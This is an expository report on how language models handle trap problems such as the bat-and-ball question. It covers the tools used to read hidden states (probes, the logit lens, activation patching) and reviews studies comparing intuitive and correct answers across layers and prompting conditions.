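# Intuitive and correct answers inside language models on problems that invite a wrong first answer

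## Trap problems and the tools for reading hidden states

A trap problem is a question that brings one particular wrong answer to mind before the right one. The best-known example is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think of 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

The numbers in the problem make 10 cents an attractive answer. Kahneman and Frederick, quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited*, pointed out that $1.10 "separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents", and that 10 cents is a plausible price for a ball. So the reader subtracts one given number from the other and stops. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20. If the ball costs b, the bat costs b + 1.00, and the two together cost 2b + 1.00 = 1.10. That gives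 2b = 0.10, so b = 0.05. For any total T and difference D, the quick answer is T − D and the right one is (T − D)/2. The quick answer is therefore always exactly double the right one in this family of problems, which makes the two answers harder to find inside a model.

The difficulty of the bat-and-ball problem depends on its numbers as well as its equation. Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, included the problem in a three-question test and compared it with a similar one, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is identical (the bagel costs 12 cents), yet people got the bat-and-ball problem wrong far more often, presumably because 37 cents has no obvious split into two prices. He also found evidence that people think of 10 cents first. Those who answered 5 cents had often crossed out a 10 in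 the margin, and nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, compared with 62% among those who answered 5.

When a language model replies at once, its reply doesn't show whether 10 cents came up on the way to 5, or 5 on the way to 10. To find out, researchers have to look at the numbers the model computes internally. The *intuitive answer* is the specific wrong answer that a trap problem invites (10 cents), and the *correct answer* is the one that working the problem through gives (5 cents). The *immediate answer* is whatever a model replies when it may not write reasoning first. It can be the intuitive answer, the correct answer or some other error, such as 55 cents. A *chain of thought* is reasoning that a model writes out before its final answer, and it often helps the model avoid the intuitive answer. *Thinking Fast and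 Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) reports that asking one GPT-3 model to use algebra cut its intuitive answers from 80% to 29%.

It matters what such a model's hidden states contain after it has read the problem and before it writes anything, because some researchers hope to use probes fitted without correct labels to extract what a model knows in areas where people cannot check the answer. If such a method returns the common human error instead of the better answer, the failure will be hard to notice, since a human checker would expect to see that error. Nobody appears to have tested this directly on bat-and-ball problems, so the evidence has to come from related experiments.

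### How a transformer carries hidden states

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer does two things. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, so that the vector at "ball" can pick up "1 dollar more". Then a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position on its own. The layer adds both results to the vector it received, without overwriting it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying model internals, set this out as a running sum:

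state after a layer = state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

A *hidden state* is the value of that sum at one layer and one token position. After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. It uses those scores to pick the next token, appends that token to the text and repeats the process.

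A model has a fixed number of layers, so if it must answer immediately, it has to get from the problem to the first token of its answer in a single pass through them. Written reasoning loosens that limit because each step the model writes, such as "2b = 0.10", becomes input that the next pass can build on.

This report focuses mainly on the *pre-reasoning state*, the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. Tokens can't attend to later tokens, so this is the only prompt position whose state can draw on the whole prompt, and the model computes its first output token from it. But later tokens can also draw on the states at earlier positions, so an answer that is missing at the last token might still be present a few tokens before it.

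### Four possibilities

The simplest possibility is that the pre-reasoning state holds only the intuitive answer. Across many trap problems, one could then recover the intuitive answer (the 10) from that state, but could identify the correct answer (the 5) no better than by guessing. Immediate answers would mostly be wrong, and a chain of thought would have to overturn the intuitive answer to reach the correct one.

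If the hidden state held only the correct answer, immediate answers should mostly be right and the chain of thought would matter little, so cutting it short or corrupting a line of it should not change the final answer. A wrong immediate answer would then need a separate explanation, such as a late layer that disrupts the correct answer.

The state could also hold both answers. The reply would then depend on which is stronger by the last layer, and weakening the 10 should be enough to make the model answer 5 without any extra reasoning. This is the case in which a probe fitted without labels could find either answer, depending on their *salience*, meaning how strongly each stands out in the hidden states.

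Finally, the model may start without a settled answer and compute the correct one as it writes. The 5 should then become readable only partway through the chain of thought, around the line that produces it, and changing that line should change the final answer.

These cases are idealised, and a real model may fall between them. A state with no settled answer could still lean slightly towards 10. A model may also have memorised the famous wording and hold the correct answer, 5, for that problem, but hold no correct answer for a version about a potato and a camera at 1.40 dollars. Which case applies can therefore differ between problems and between models.

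### Three tools

A *supervised probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains on hidden states with known labels and then tests on problems it has not seen. It is usually linear and computes Wh + b, where h is the hidden state and W and b are numbers fitted to the training examples. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2024) used probes to study problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", with single-digit values throughout. They trained a separate probe for each token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 more, excluding from the test set any sum that appeared in training.

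For the two-step problem just given, the best probe before the chain of thought read the final answer correctly in 18% to 26% of cases across nine models, compared with at least 93% during the chain. This is the pattern expected under the fourth possibility. The problems contained no trap, however, so the result doesn't show whether the hidden states would have held an intuitive answer in place of the correct one.

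In Qwen2.5-7B, values that took one calculation were readable before the chain of thought in about 36% to 51% of cases, while values that took two or three were readable in only 17% to 23%. The intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball problem takes one subtraction, and the correct answer takes a subtraction and a halving. If the pattern carried over, the intuitive answer would have a head start in the pre-reasoning state simply because it takes one step fewer. This extrapolates from toy arithmetic, so it is tentative.

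The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's own output matrix to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, as if that layer were the last, and shows which tokens would score highest. On the bat-and-ball problem, one would compare the scores of "10" and "5" at each layer. This works only if the prompt ends just before the token where the two answers differ. If the model is about to write a price in dollars, both answers begin with "0.", so the first token is the same for both.

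The lens can show a better answer in the middle layers than the model's final one. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave older models a set of wrongly labelled examples and then asked them to classify a new text. In GPT-J, switching off everything after layer 16 raised average accuracy from about 37% to 48%, because the late layers were copying the wrong labels.

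A reading that shows no answer is harder to interpret. Middle layers may store information in a format that doesn't fit the output matrix, so the lens can miss an answer that is present. The *tuned lens* corrects for this by learning a translation for each layer, but it is trained to match the model's final output distribution. Barez and colleagues warn that it can skip over intermediate steps as a result. This is a serious drawback for trap problems, where the goal is to detect a candidate answer that the model later drops.

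Probes and lenses read hidden states without changing them. In *activation patching*, a researcher copies a hidden state from one run into another, lets the remaining layers proceed as usual and checks whether the answer changes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) ran the same question twice, once telling the model to reason step by step and once telling it to give only the answer. They saved the hidden state at each token of the written reasoning. Then they replaced the state at the last prompt token of the answer-only run with each saved state in turn, at the same layer, and checked the reply.

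Over 25 tasks, 17% of the saved states made Llama 3.1 8B answer correctly, and 28% did so for Qwen 2.5 7B. An equivalent test for the bat-and-ball problem would take a state from just after "2b = 0.10" in the reasoning run, put it into the answer-only run, and check whether the answer changes from 10 to 5. If it did, that would show that the state contains enough information to produce the right answer. It would not show that the answer-only run already had the 5. If anything, it would suggest that the answer-only run was missing something.

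### Readable does not mean used

A probe can decode a property from a hidden state even if that property doesn't affect what the model does next. Barez and colleagues list several ways this can happen. The information may be left over from earlier processing and unused by later layers. The probe may be detecting something that is only correlated with the property. Or the probe may be powerful enough to compute the property itself.

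The bat-and-ball problem is very vulnerable to the last of these. Both T − D and (T − D)/2 are linear functions of two numbers in the prompt. A linear probe trained to output a price could find those numbers in the hidden state, subtract one from the other, and halve the result for the correct answer. It could therefore score well even if the model had never computed either answer. The doubling noted earlier makes this worse, because halving the output of a probe for the intuitive answer gives a probe for the correct one.

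To separate the two, a study needs problems in which they are related differently. One such problem is the *matched control*, a version changed as little as possible so that the quick answer is right. If the bat costs 1 dollar, instead of 1 dollar more than the ball, the ball does cost 10 cents.

One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe reads is *amnesic probing*. The researcher subtracts the part of the hidden state that lies along the probe's direction, then runs the rest of the model. If removing the "10 cents" direction changes the reply, the model was probably relying on it. An unchanged reply is weaker evidence that it wasn't, since the same information may reach the output by another route. The subtraction can also remove more than the researcher intended.

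### Four things a probe can read

Researchers describe quite different probes as finding "the answer", which causes much confusion. A probe learns whatever its labels mark, and for a trap problem the labels could mark at least four things: the intuitive answer, the correct answer, the answer the model will eventually give, or whether that answer will be right. Here are the labels that three runs on the bat-and-ball problem would produce.

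| What the model does | Intuitive answer | Correct answer | Eventual answer | Will it be right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies at once with 10 cents | 10 | 5 | 10 | No |
| Reasons in writing and reaches 5 cents | 10 | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Reasons in writing, halves the total and ends at 55 cents | 10 | 5 | 55 | No |

The problem determines the first two labels, the intuitive answer and the correct answer, but the model's eventual answer can vary between runs. If a model nearly always falls for the trap, a probe for its eventual answer is in effect a probe for the intuitive one. If the model nearly always avoids the trap, the same probe will appear to detect the correct answer. Distinguishing these labels requires problems on which the model sometimes gives the intuitive answer and sometimes the correct one. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) maintains the distinction in a multiple-choice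 setting, with separate tests for which option is correct and which option letter the model will output.

The label in the last column is whether the model answers correctly, not a price. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe of this kind on the hidden state at the last token of the question, before the model produced any output. The probe's direction was the difference between the average hidden state for questions the model went on to answer correctly and the average for those it got wrong. After training on trivia, the probe predicted success on other factual questions but was near chance on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems that are much more like the bat-and-ball problem than trivia is.

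A model also may not represent its own correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) describes correctness as "a relation between output and world" that the model need not encode. In its experiments, hidden states improved the prediction by at most about 3 percentage points over plain features of the prompt, which was within the noise.

A probe that predicts whether a model will succeed can also do well just by detecting hard questions. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) applied a probe to the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning on logic puzzles, before the model had stated an answer. The probe ranked a run that would end correctly above one that would not about 76% of the time. On a second set of puzzles, simple facts about the question combined with the model's token confidence did about as well. Some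 signal remained when the comparison was between a right and a wrong attempt at the same puzzle, where difficulty cannot help. On trap problems, the shortcut would be easy to miss. A probe could learn that the model often fails on questions containing "costs 1 dollar more than" and predict its failures quite well, even if the state it reads contains neither the intuitive answer, 10, nor the correct answer, 5.

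## Cognitive reflection questions with and without written reasoning

The fall in intuitive answers when a GPT-3 model used algebra was one result of a broader study of trap problems. The published version, *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2023), reports tests of ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on 150 trap problems and 50 trick questions about general knowledge. Earlier researchers had used three questions copied word for word from human experiments. That was too few for statistical analysis, and the models had probably seen the questions and their solutions in training.

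### The problems and the scoring

The 150 problems come in three types of 50 each. Price problems are modeled on the bat-and-ball problem. For example, a potato and a camera cost $1.40 together, and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. The intuitive price for the camera is 40 cents, but the correct one is 20 cents. In rate problems, 7 people take 7 hours to tailor 7 jackets, and the question is how long 4 people need for 4 jackets. The intuitive answer is 4 hours, but each person spends 7 hours on one jacket, so 4 people also need 7 hours. In doubling problems, a colony of bats, for example, doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the question is how long it takes to fill half the cave. Halving the time gives 30 days, but the correct answer is 59.

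The researchers generated the price and rate problems automatically. The assistants they hired to write the doubling problems did not know the hypothesis. The researchers set every model to pick its most likely next token and sorted the replies by hand into correct, intuitive and *atypical*. The atypical group covers every other wrong or evasive reply. They gave each of 455 people one problem of each type and one trick question.

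The new price problems change the objects but keep the original's easy arithmetic. In the list that Hagendorff and colleagues published, subtracting the price difference from the total always leaves an amount whose only non-zero digit is 1, 2, 3 or 4. For example, a total of $1.40 leaves 40 cents, and a total of $520 leaves $20. A model that recognised the pattern would only need to know half of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to answer all 50 problems.

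The rate problems have a different weakness. Both candidate answers appear in the prompt, and the correct number appears more often than the intuitive one. Two of the smaller GPT-3 models got 15% of the 150 problems right, almost all on rate problems. Hagendorff and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to repeat the most frequent number in the prompt. Similarly, a probe that found "7" in a hidden state after the jacket problem could be detecting a number repeated in the prompt rather than a worked-out answer.

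### Larger models gave the intuitive answer more often

The early models gave intuitive answers less than 5% of the time. This rose to 21% for GPT-3-curie and to between 70% and 90% for the largest GPT-3 models. GPT-3-davinci-003, the last of these, gave the intuitive answer 80% of the time and the correct answer 5% of the time. It gave the intuitive answer to all 50 price problems. People gave the intuitive answer 55% of the time and the correct one 38% of the time.

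A model has to understand a fair amount to make this mistake. To answer 40 cents, it must pick out the two prices, connect them with the question and subtract. GPT-1 replied "a lot" to one doubling problem, and a version of GPT-2 replied that the colony would take 60 days to double. Larger models began to understand the problems well enough to take the shortcut.

The ChatGPT models broke this pattern. ChatGPT-3.5 answered 59% of the problems correctly and gave the intuitive answer to 15%, while ChatGPT-4 answered 96% correctly and never gave the intuitive answer. Both models are long out of date, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't show the answers the models would have given before writing out any reasoning, because 97% of ChatGPT-3.5's replies and 85% of ChatGPT-4's included written reasoning. The older models had replied with a phrase or a single sentence.

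Hagendorff and colleagues argued that weak arithmetic could not explain the earlier errors, since the intuitive answer to a price or doubling problem also takes a calculation. This argument is good for the doubling problems, where both answers take one operation, but weaker for the price problems, where the correct answer takes one more operation than the intuitive one. They also argued that an intuitive answer must come from a fast, automatic process because models have no internal means of deliberating. They inferred this from how transformers are built. They measured only replies and left the models' internal activations for later work. The two answers could still compete within a forward pass, which runs through many layers. Researchers have since examined this possibility by studying models layer by layer on similar problems.

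### Encouraging and preventing written reasoning

When each problem included an added sentence that proposed using algebra, GPT-3-davinci-003 wrote out its working every time. Its correct answers rose from 5% to 28%, but its atypical answers also rose, from 15% to 43%, so the model often avoided the intuitive answer only to make some other mistake. The effect depended heavily on the type of problem. Correct answers rose from none to 42% on price problems, but only from 12% to 16% on doubling problems, where about half the replies still gave the intuitive answer after working through some algebra.

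To prevent written reasoning, Hagendorff and colleagues asked the two chat models for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. Both models complied in every reply, so they answered without writing out any reasoning first. The table gives the share of correct answers by type, as broken down in the preprint.

| Type of problem | ChatGPT-3.5, free to reason | ChatGPT-3.5, answer only | ChatGPT-4, free to reason | ChatGPT-4, answer only |
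|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 100% | 80% | 100% | 84% |
| Rate | 24% | 28% | 86% | 80% |
| Doubling | 56% | 88% | 100% | 100% |

When ChatGPT-4 could not write out its reasoning, its overall accuracy in this comparison fell slightly, from 95% to 88%, and its intuitive but wrong answers rose from 0% to 10%. It still answered most problems correctly without working through them in writing.

The researchers reported no significant overall change for ChatGPT-3.5, but its performance shifted in opposite directions on two types of problem. Without written reasoning, it did worse on price problems and much better on doubling problems. When it was free to reason about doubling problems, none of its mistakes were the intuitive answer. In one reply reproduced in the preprint, it used an exponential equation and logarithms to get from 60 days to 59, which works but leaves more room for error than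 subtracting one day. On rate problems, written reasoning did not always correct the intuitive answer, as 38% of the model's replies contained reasoning and still ended at that answer.

These immediate answers narrow the four possibilities for the pre-reasoning state. If a model replies "20 cents" without any working, the correct answer must be stronger than the intuitive one by the last layer at the point where the two replies diverge. The state is therefore very unlikely to hold only the intuitive answer for that problem. The reply doesn't show whether the intuitive answer, 40 cents, was also present but weaker.

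### Could the models have remembered the answers?

A model that answers correctly right away might have worked through the problem internally, or might have applied a rule it learned for problems with this wording. To test how easily a model picks up such a rule, Hagendorff and colleagues put solved examples of the same type before each problem and asked davinci-003 to answer directly. Two examples raised its accuracy on rate problems from 2% to 92%. It needed seven examples to go from 12% to 92% on doubling problems, and thirty to go from 0% to 78% on price problems.

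The order makes sense because a rate problem only requires repeating the stated time and a doubling problem only requires subtracting one, while a price problem requires a subtraction and a halving. A model can apply any of these rules without representing why the answer is correct. Hagendorff and colleagues thought that the chat models had probably met enough similar problems in training to answer this way, and acknowledged that some models may have solved the problems "from memory". Because the problems used new objects and numbers, the models could not simply have recalled a particular question, but they may still have recalled the rule.

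The 150 problems include no matched controls, which would reveal whether a model halves by default. *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Mathematics?* (2024) describes a comparable change to rate problems. People who worked together in the original problem walked together in the altered one, so the number of people did not affect the distance. Claude 3's accuracy fell from 62% to 22%. Across the models tested, 52.8% of the errors on the altered problems still involved using the number of people in the calculation.

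The trick questions about general knowledge show a different gap, between the facts a model has stored and the facts it uses. One question asked which artist designed the Sagrada Família in Madrid. The intuitive reply, Antoni Gaudí, overlooks that the church is in Barcelona. Hagendorff and colleagues counted that reply as intuitive only if the model could say where the church was when asked in a new session. By this standard, davinci-003 answered 72% of the questions intuitively.

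Telling the model to think carefully and check for invalid assumptions raised its correct answers from 18% to 54%. That may overstate the improvement, because all 50 questions contained an error, so a model that treated every question as flawed would have scored well. The knowledge check is still a useful warning for anyone reading hidden states, because a fact that a model can produce on request may be absent from its state before reasoning when the question suggests a different answer.

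### Asking for an answer and comparing two answers

A model's reply is only one string out of a whole distribution. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, reused the same trap problems to look at more of that distribution. They tested 13 base models, meaning models with no further training to follow instructions, with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. In one condition each model wrote an answer freely. In the other, *forced choice*, they calculated a score for the correct answer and one for the intuitive answer and checked which was higher. For an answer a made of n tokens, the score is the mean log probability:

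score(a) = [log p(a₁) + log p(a₂) + … + log p(aₙ)] / n

Each probability is conditional on the problem and the answer's preceding tokens. Dividing by n adjusts for length, so that answers such as "$3" and "$1.50" can be compared. The adjustment is imperfect because the last tokens of a longer answer are often easy to predict and can raise its average.

In a forced choice, small models slightly preferred the correct answer to the intuitive one, but when they wrote freely, they mostly gave atypical answers. Both results can come from the same probability distribution. If a model gives "5 cents" a probability of 2% and "10 cents" a probability of 1%, and spreads the remaining 97% over other replies, it will pass the forced choice but almost never write the correct answer. The larger models strongly preferred the intuitive answer, so they failed under both methods.

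Hu and Frank argue that harder ways of asking hide what small models can do. Their evidence for this is weak on trap problems. The gap between the two methods tended to shrink as models grew, but the interaction between model size and method was not significant, although it was in the other three areas they tested. The small models' slight preference for the correct answer also may not reflect any understanding of the problems. Hu and Frank averaged over the three types of problem, and on rate problems a model that favours the number that appears most often in the prompt will favour the correct one.

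Forced choice lets a researcher looking inside a model compare the two answers that matter and ignore the rest. But one answer will always score higher, even if the model has computed neither 5 nor 10, and this "preference" could easily be mistaken for an encoded answer. It is therefore worth reporting the combined probability of the two answers as well as which one is more probable.

### Riddles with the trick removed

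By 2026 the famous trap problems were poor tests of frontier models because their solutions were widely available online. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) made use of this in *The Riddle Riddle*, collecting 30 riddles and changing a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that Sunday is his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, and the answer is that Monday comes after Sunday.

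They asked nine models all 60 questions, ten times each, and requested one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. Another language model graded the replies and recorded whether the answering model took the question literally or looked for a trick. A person independently graded 240 of the replies and agreed closely with the grading model. For the main results, any answer that resolved the question logically counted as correct, and stricter scoring led to the same conclusions.

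On average, the models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. A group of 100 people did better on the altered versions (80.5%) than on the genuine riddles (50.5%). Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops, from 98.8% to 30.1% as estimated by a regression that accounts for differences in riddle difficulty, or from 97.7% to 34.6% in plain averages. In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered versions, the models responded as if the trick were still there.

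To check for memorisation, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of a riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Across the models, better recall of a riddle was associated with higher accuracy on it and lower accuracy on its altered version, as one would expect if the altered question triggers the memorised solution.

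But memory cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro also reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly, yet scored 97.8% on the originals and 91.1% on the altered versions. It could evidently give the famous solutions without repeating them where they no longer applied. It may have done this by reasoning before it answered. The researchers state that no model used an extended reasoning mode, but they report switching that mode off only for Qwen3.5 and leaving the other models on their default settings. If Gemini's defaults allowed some unseen reasoning, its scores would be weak evidence about its immediate answers.

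Many of the altered riddles still end by asking how this is possible, which suggests that something needs explaining. Others are so open-ended that the expected answer is hard to guess. One asks what has keys and can open locks, and the listed answer is a locksmith or anyone else with keys. People did well on the same wording, so these flaws can't explain the whole reversal, but they make 30.1% an unreliable estimate of how often Opus would miss a plain question.

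### Whose intuition does a trap problem capture?

Psychologists choose trap problems because a particular wrong answer comes to people first, as Frederick's crossed-out tens suggest, but that answer may not come first to a language model. It usually did for davinci-003, but other tests found less overlap between models' wrong answers and people's. *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* reports that most of the models' wrong answers did not follow the known human biases. GPT-3.5 showed these biases most often, in 21.7% of its responses.

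A recent model may well answer first with the famous solution. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) found this pattern with 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that changed the correct answer. The best of 11 models were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the variants, mostly because they repeated the stock solution. Prompts that encouraged reasoning helped but did not close the gap. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes a similar set of puzzles edited to be trivial, including one about finding the counterfeit among 12 coins that now states that all 12 are counterfeit. Its failure rates need more careful interpretation because the puzzle writers were instructed to keep editing until large models gave the old answer.

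If a probe finds 5 cents in a model's state before it reasons about the bat-and-ball problem, it may be detecting a memorized answer rather than a solution. A model trained on the solution hundreds of times may associate the wording with 5 as automatically as a person associates it with 10. In the matched control, the bat costs exactly $1, so the remembered 5 is the tempting wrong answer. If the probe still finds 5 there, it has probably picked up the famous answer, and labeling that "the correct answer" would misdescribe what the model represents.

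Researchers therefore need to measure a model's first answer, which they can do easily by collecting immediate answers to the original problem and its matched control before fitting any probe. A model that answers 10 to both is taking the human shortcut, and one that answers 5 to both is probably reciting. Only a model that answers 5 to the original and 10 to the control gives behavioural evidence of telling the problems apart, though it may have learned a separate rule for each wording.

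### When reasoning spoils a right answer

Writing out reasoning can turn a correct first answer into a wrong one, as with ChatGPT-3.5 on the doubling problems. *Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens by running two small models on 6,828 multiple-choice questions from a school science dataset, once with their reasoning mode on and once with it off. Reasoning made Qwen3-8B's answer wrong on 1.05% of the questions and corrected it on 10.91%. For Hunyuan-7B, the figures were 7.50% and 20.45%.

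Reasoning helped far more often than it hurt. Some of the apparent harm may be luck, because a model that guesses between a few options will sometimes be right the first time and wrong the second. When Zhao and colleagues read the reasoning behind these lost answers, they often found that the model had focused on a minor detail or applied a rule that did not fit. But these were ordinary science questions, and the rates could be quite different on trap problems.

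*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) includes an example closer to a trap problem, an altered version of Fibonacci's rabbit puzzle. The original puzzle is to work out how a population grows when each pair keeps producing new pairs. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile. A model without extended reasoning concluded that the population stays the same. A reasoning-trained model considered that reading, dismissed it as trivial, decided that the infertility must be temporary and returned to the Fibonacci sequence. The example shows that a chain of thought can lead towards the memorised solution even after the model has written down the fact that rules it out. Because it compares two models, it does not show one model abandoning its own first answer.

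## Which answer leads at each layer of a single forward pass

An immediate reply of "20 cents" to the potato-and-camera problem doesn't show which answer led in the model's earlier layers. In the workshop paper *Deep and Shallow Thinking in a Single Forward Pass*, Hu and Franke (2024) examined those layers with the logit lens, which reads each layer as though it were the last. They gave a small set of models trap problems written by Hagendorff and colleagues, which the models answered without writing out any reasoning. The intuitive answer tended to lead in early layers, even when the correct one led by the final layer.

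This evidence is unusually direct but preliminary. Hu and Franke call it suggestive, and in later work they called the study exploratory. They could shift a model's final preference by adding statements about personality or about physical and social circumstances, so the order in which the two answers lead across the layers may also depend on how the prompt is worded.

In the price problems, the intuitive answer could lead in early layers because the model is copying part of a number from the prompt, without having subtracted anything. A total of $1.40 contains the digits of the intuitive answer, 40 cents, and $1.10 contains those of 10 cents, but the correct answers, 20 and 5, don't appear in the prompts. In the rate problems, copying favours the correct answer, which appears more often in the prompt. The doubling problems are the best test of the three because a prompt about 60 days contains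 neither 30 nor 59. If the intuitive answer also leads early there, copying can't be the explanation.

### Scoring the lead at each layer

Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025) ran a larger study, *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, with 18 base language models from six families, ranging from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Llama-3.1 405B. They replaced the arithmetic problems with questions that have a simpler trap. For example, a model reads "The capital of Illinois is", and the researchers compare the probabilities of Springfield, the correct answer, and Chicago, the intuitive one.

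In 42 of the 62 capital questions, the *competitor* is the most populous city in its state or country, like Chicago. The other 20 pair the capital with a city that few people would name, such as Marseilles for France. In a second version of the task, the prompt mentions both cities before asking for the capital, and the researchers average the results over the two orders of the cities.

Other items ask whether a whale is a mammal or a fish, with salmon as an example that has no competing answer. Some items involve gender, such as "The carpenter is somebody's grandmother. The carpenter is a", where the stereotype suggests "man". The rest are syllogisms, and in some of them logical validity conflicts with common belief.

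At each layer ℓ, Hu and colleagues calculate the log-odds of the correct answer over the intuitive one:

log-odds(ℓ) = log p(correct at layer ℓ) − log p(intuitive at layer ℓ)

Each p is the probability that the logit lens gives to the answer's first token. A positive value means the correct answer leads. At −2, the intuitive answer is e² (about 7.4) times as probable as the correct one.

They then reduce the series of log-odds to two scores. For the *change of mind* score, let m be the lowest log-odds at any layer, which is where the intuitive answer has its biggest lead. If m is zero or more, the intuitive answer never led and the score is 0. Otherwise:

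change of mind = min(0, log-odds at the last layer) − m

If the correct answer wins in the end, the first term is 0 and the score is the intuitive answer's biggest lead. If the intuitive answer wins, the score is how far its lead has shrunk since its peak.

The *time to decision* is the first layer from which the correct answer stays ahead until the end. If a model never favours the correct answer, its score is the total number of layers. The formula printed in the paper takes the maximum of all the layers from which the correct answer stays ahead, but it should take the minimum. When the correct answer wins, the last layer is one of these, so the maximum would always be the last layer.

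Here are four invented examples for a five-layer model asked for the capital of Illinois.

| Course of the lead | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Change of mind | Time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, then Springfield | −0.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | +0.5 | +1.5 | 2.0 | 4 |
| Springfield throughout | +0.5 | +1.0 | +2.0 | +2.5 | +3.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Chicago throughout | −0.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 | −2.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
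| Springfield, then Chicago | +0.5 | +1.5 | +2.0 | +0.5 | −1.0 | 0 | 5 |

In the top row, Chicago's biggest lead is 2.0, at layer 2. Springfield wins, so the change of mind is 0 − (−2.0) = 2.0. Springfield stays ahead from layer 4 onward, so the time to decision is 4.

The name "change of mind" is somewhat misleading. When Chicago leads throughout, the score is still 1.5 because its lead shrinks from 3.0 to 1.5. When Springfield leads and then loses, the score is 0, the same as if Chicago had never been in contention. So neither this score nor the time to decision can identify a model that has the right answer in its middle layers and drops it. The written definition of time to decision doesn't cover a correct answer that leads and then loses, and scoring this case as 5, the natural choice, makes it look the same as an answer that never led.

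### Results across 18 models

Hu and colleagues found that the scores for time to decision and change of mind were generally higher on questions with a competitor. On the gender sentences and the syllogisms, only the time to decision was higher.

The pattern also depended on model size. When recalling a capital that had a competitor, OLMo-2 13B favoured the intuitive city in its middle layers and the correct one later. GPT-2 favoured the intuitive city at every layer, and Llama-3.1 405B the correct one. Without a competitor, all three favoured the correct answer throughout. Mid-size models tended to have the highest change-of-mind scores, but they did so with or without a competitor, so competitors can't be the only cause. The largest models settled on the correct answer earlier on both kinds of question.

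Log-odds show which answer is ahead, but the answer that is behind may still be present. At a log-odds of +1, Chicago is still more than a third as probable as Springfield. Llama-3.1 405B could therefore hold both answers at every layer, with Springfield always ahead. Log-odds alone are not enough to match the three models to the possibilities set out at the start, with GPT-2 holding only the intuitive answer, OLMo-2 holding both and Llama-3.1 405B holding only the correct one.

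Averages can also show a reversal that doesn't occur on any single question. Suppose that the log-odds rise from −4 to −1 on half the questions and from +1 to +4 on the other half. The average rises from −1.5 to +1.5, as if the model had switched from the intuitive answer to the correct one, yet on every question the same answer leads throughout. The mean change-of-mind score would be 1.5, because the score also counts a shrinking lead. Counting the questions on which the correct answer overtakes the intuitive one would be more informative.

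The time to decision has a similar problem. A question that the model gets wrong receives the highest possible score, so harder questions will have a higher average even if the model is no slower on the ones it gets right. Models could easily make more mistakes on questions with a competitor, so showing a real delay would require comparing only questions the model answers correctly.

### Common words and early leads

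Word frequency could explain part of the difference between the two kinds of question. Chicago is presumably more common than Springfield in a model's training text, and Paris is more common than Marseilles. If the logit lens favours common words when an early layer contains little relevant information, it will favour the intuitive answer for Illinois and the correct answer for France. The same could happen with animals, since "fish" is more common than "mammal" and is the wrong answer for a whale but the right one for a salmon.

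There is some evidence of such a bias in GPT-2. A LessWrong post, *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2*, examined a fixed bias term that the model adds when it converts a hidden state into word scores. In a sample of 300,000 tokens, this term correlated with log token frequency at 0.656. Subtracting it moved the logit lens's rankings at the earliest layer by hundreds of places. Llama models don't have this term, though their early layers could still favour common words in other ways.

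This would also fit the two exceptions in the results of Hu and colleagues, the gender sentences and the syllogisms, where the change of mind was not generally higher with a competitor. The gender sentences use "man" and "woman" whether or not there is a competitor, and the syllogisms always use "valid" and "invalid", so a general preference for one of the words should largely cancel out when the two conditions are compared. But these two sets differ from the others in other ways too. Hu and colleagues describe them as reasoning tasks, which a model may handle differently from remembered facts.

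One way to check would be to compare Chicago and Springfield at each layer after the prompt "The capital of Peru is". If Chicago leads by the same amount in the early layers, its early lead after "The capital of Illinois is" doesn't depend on the mention of Illinois.

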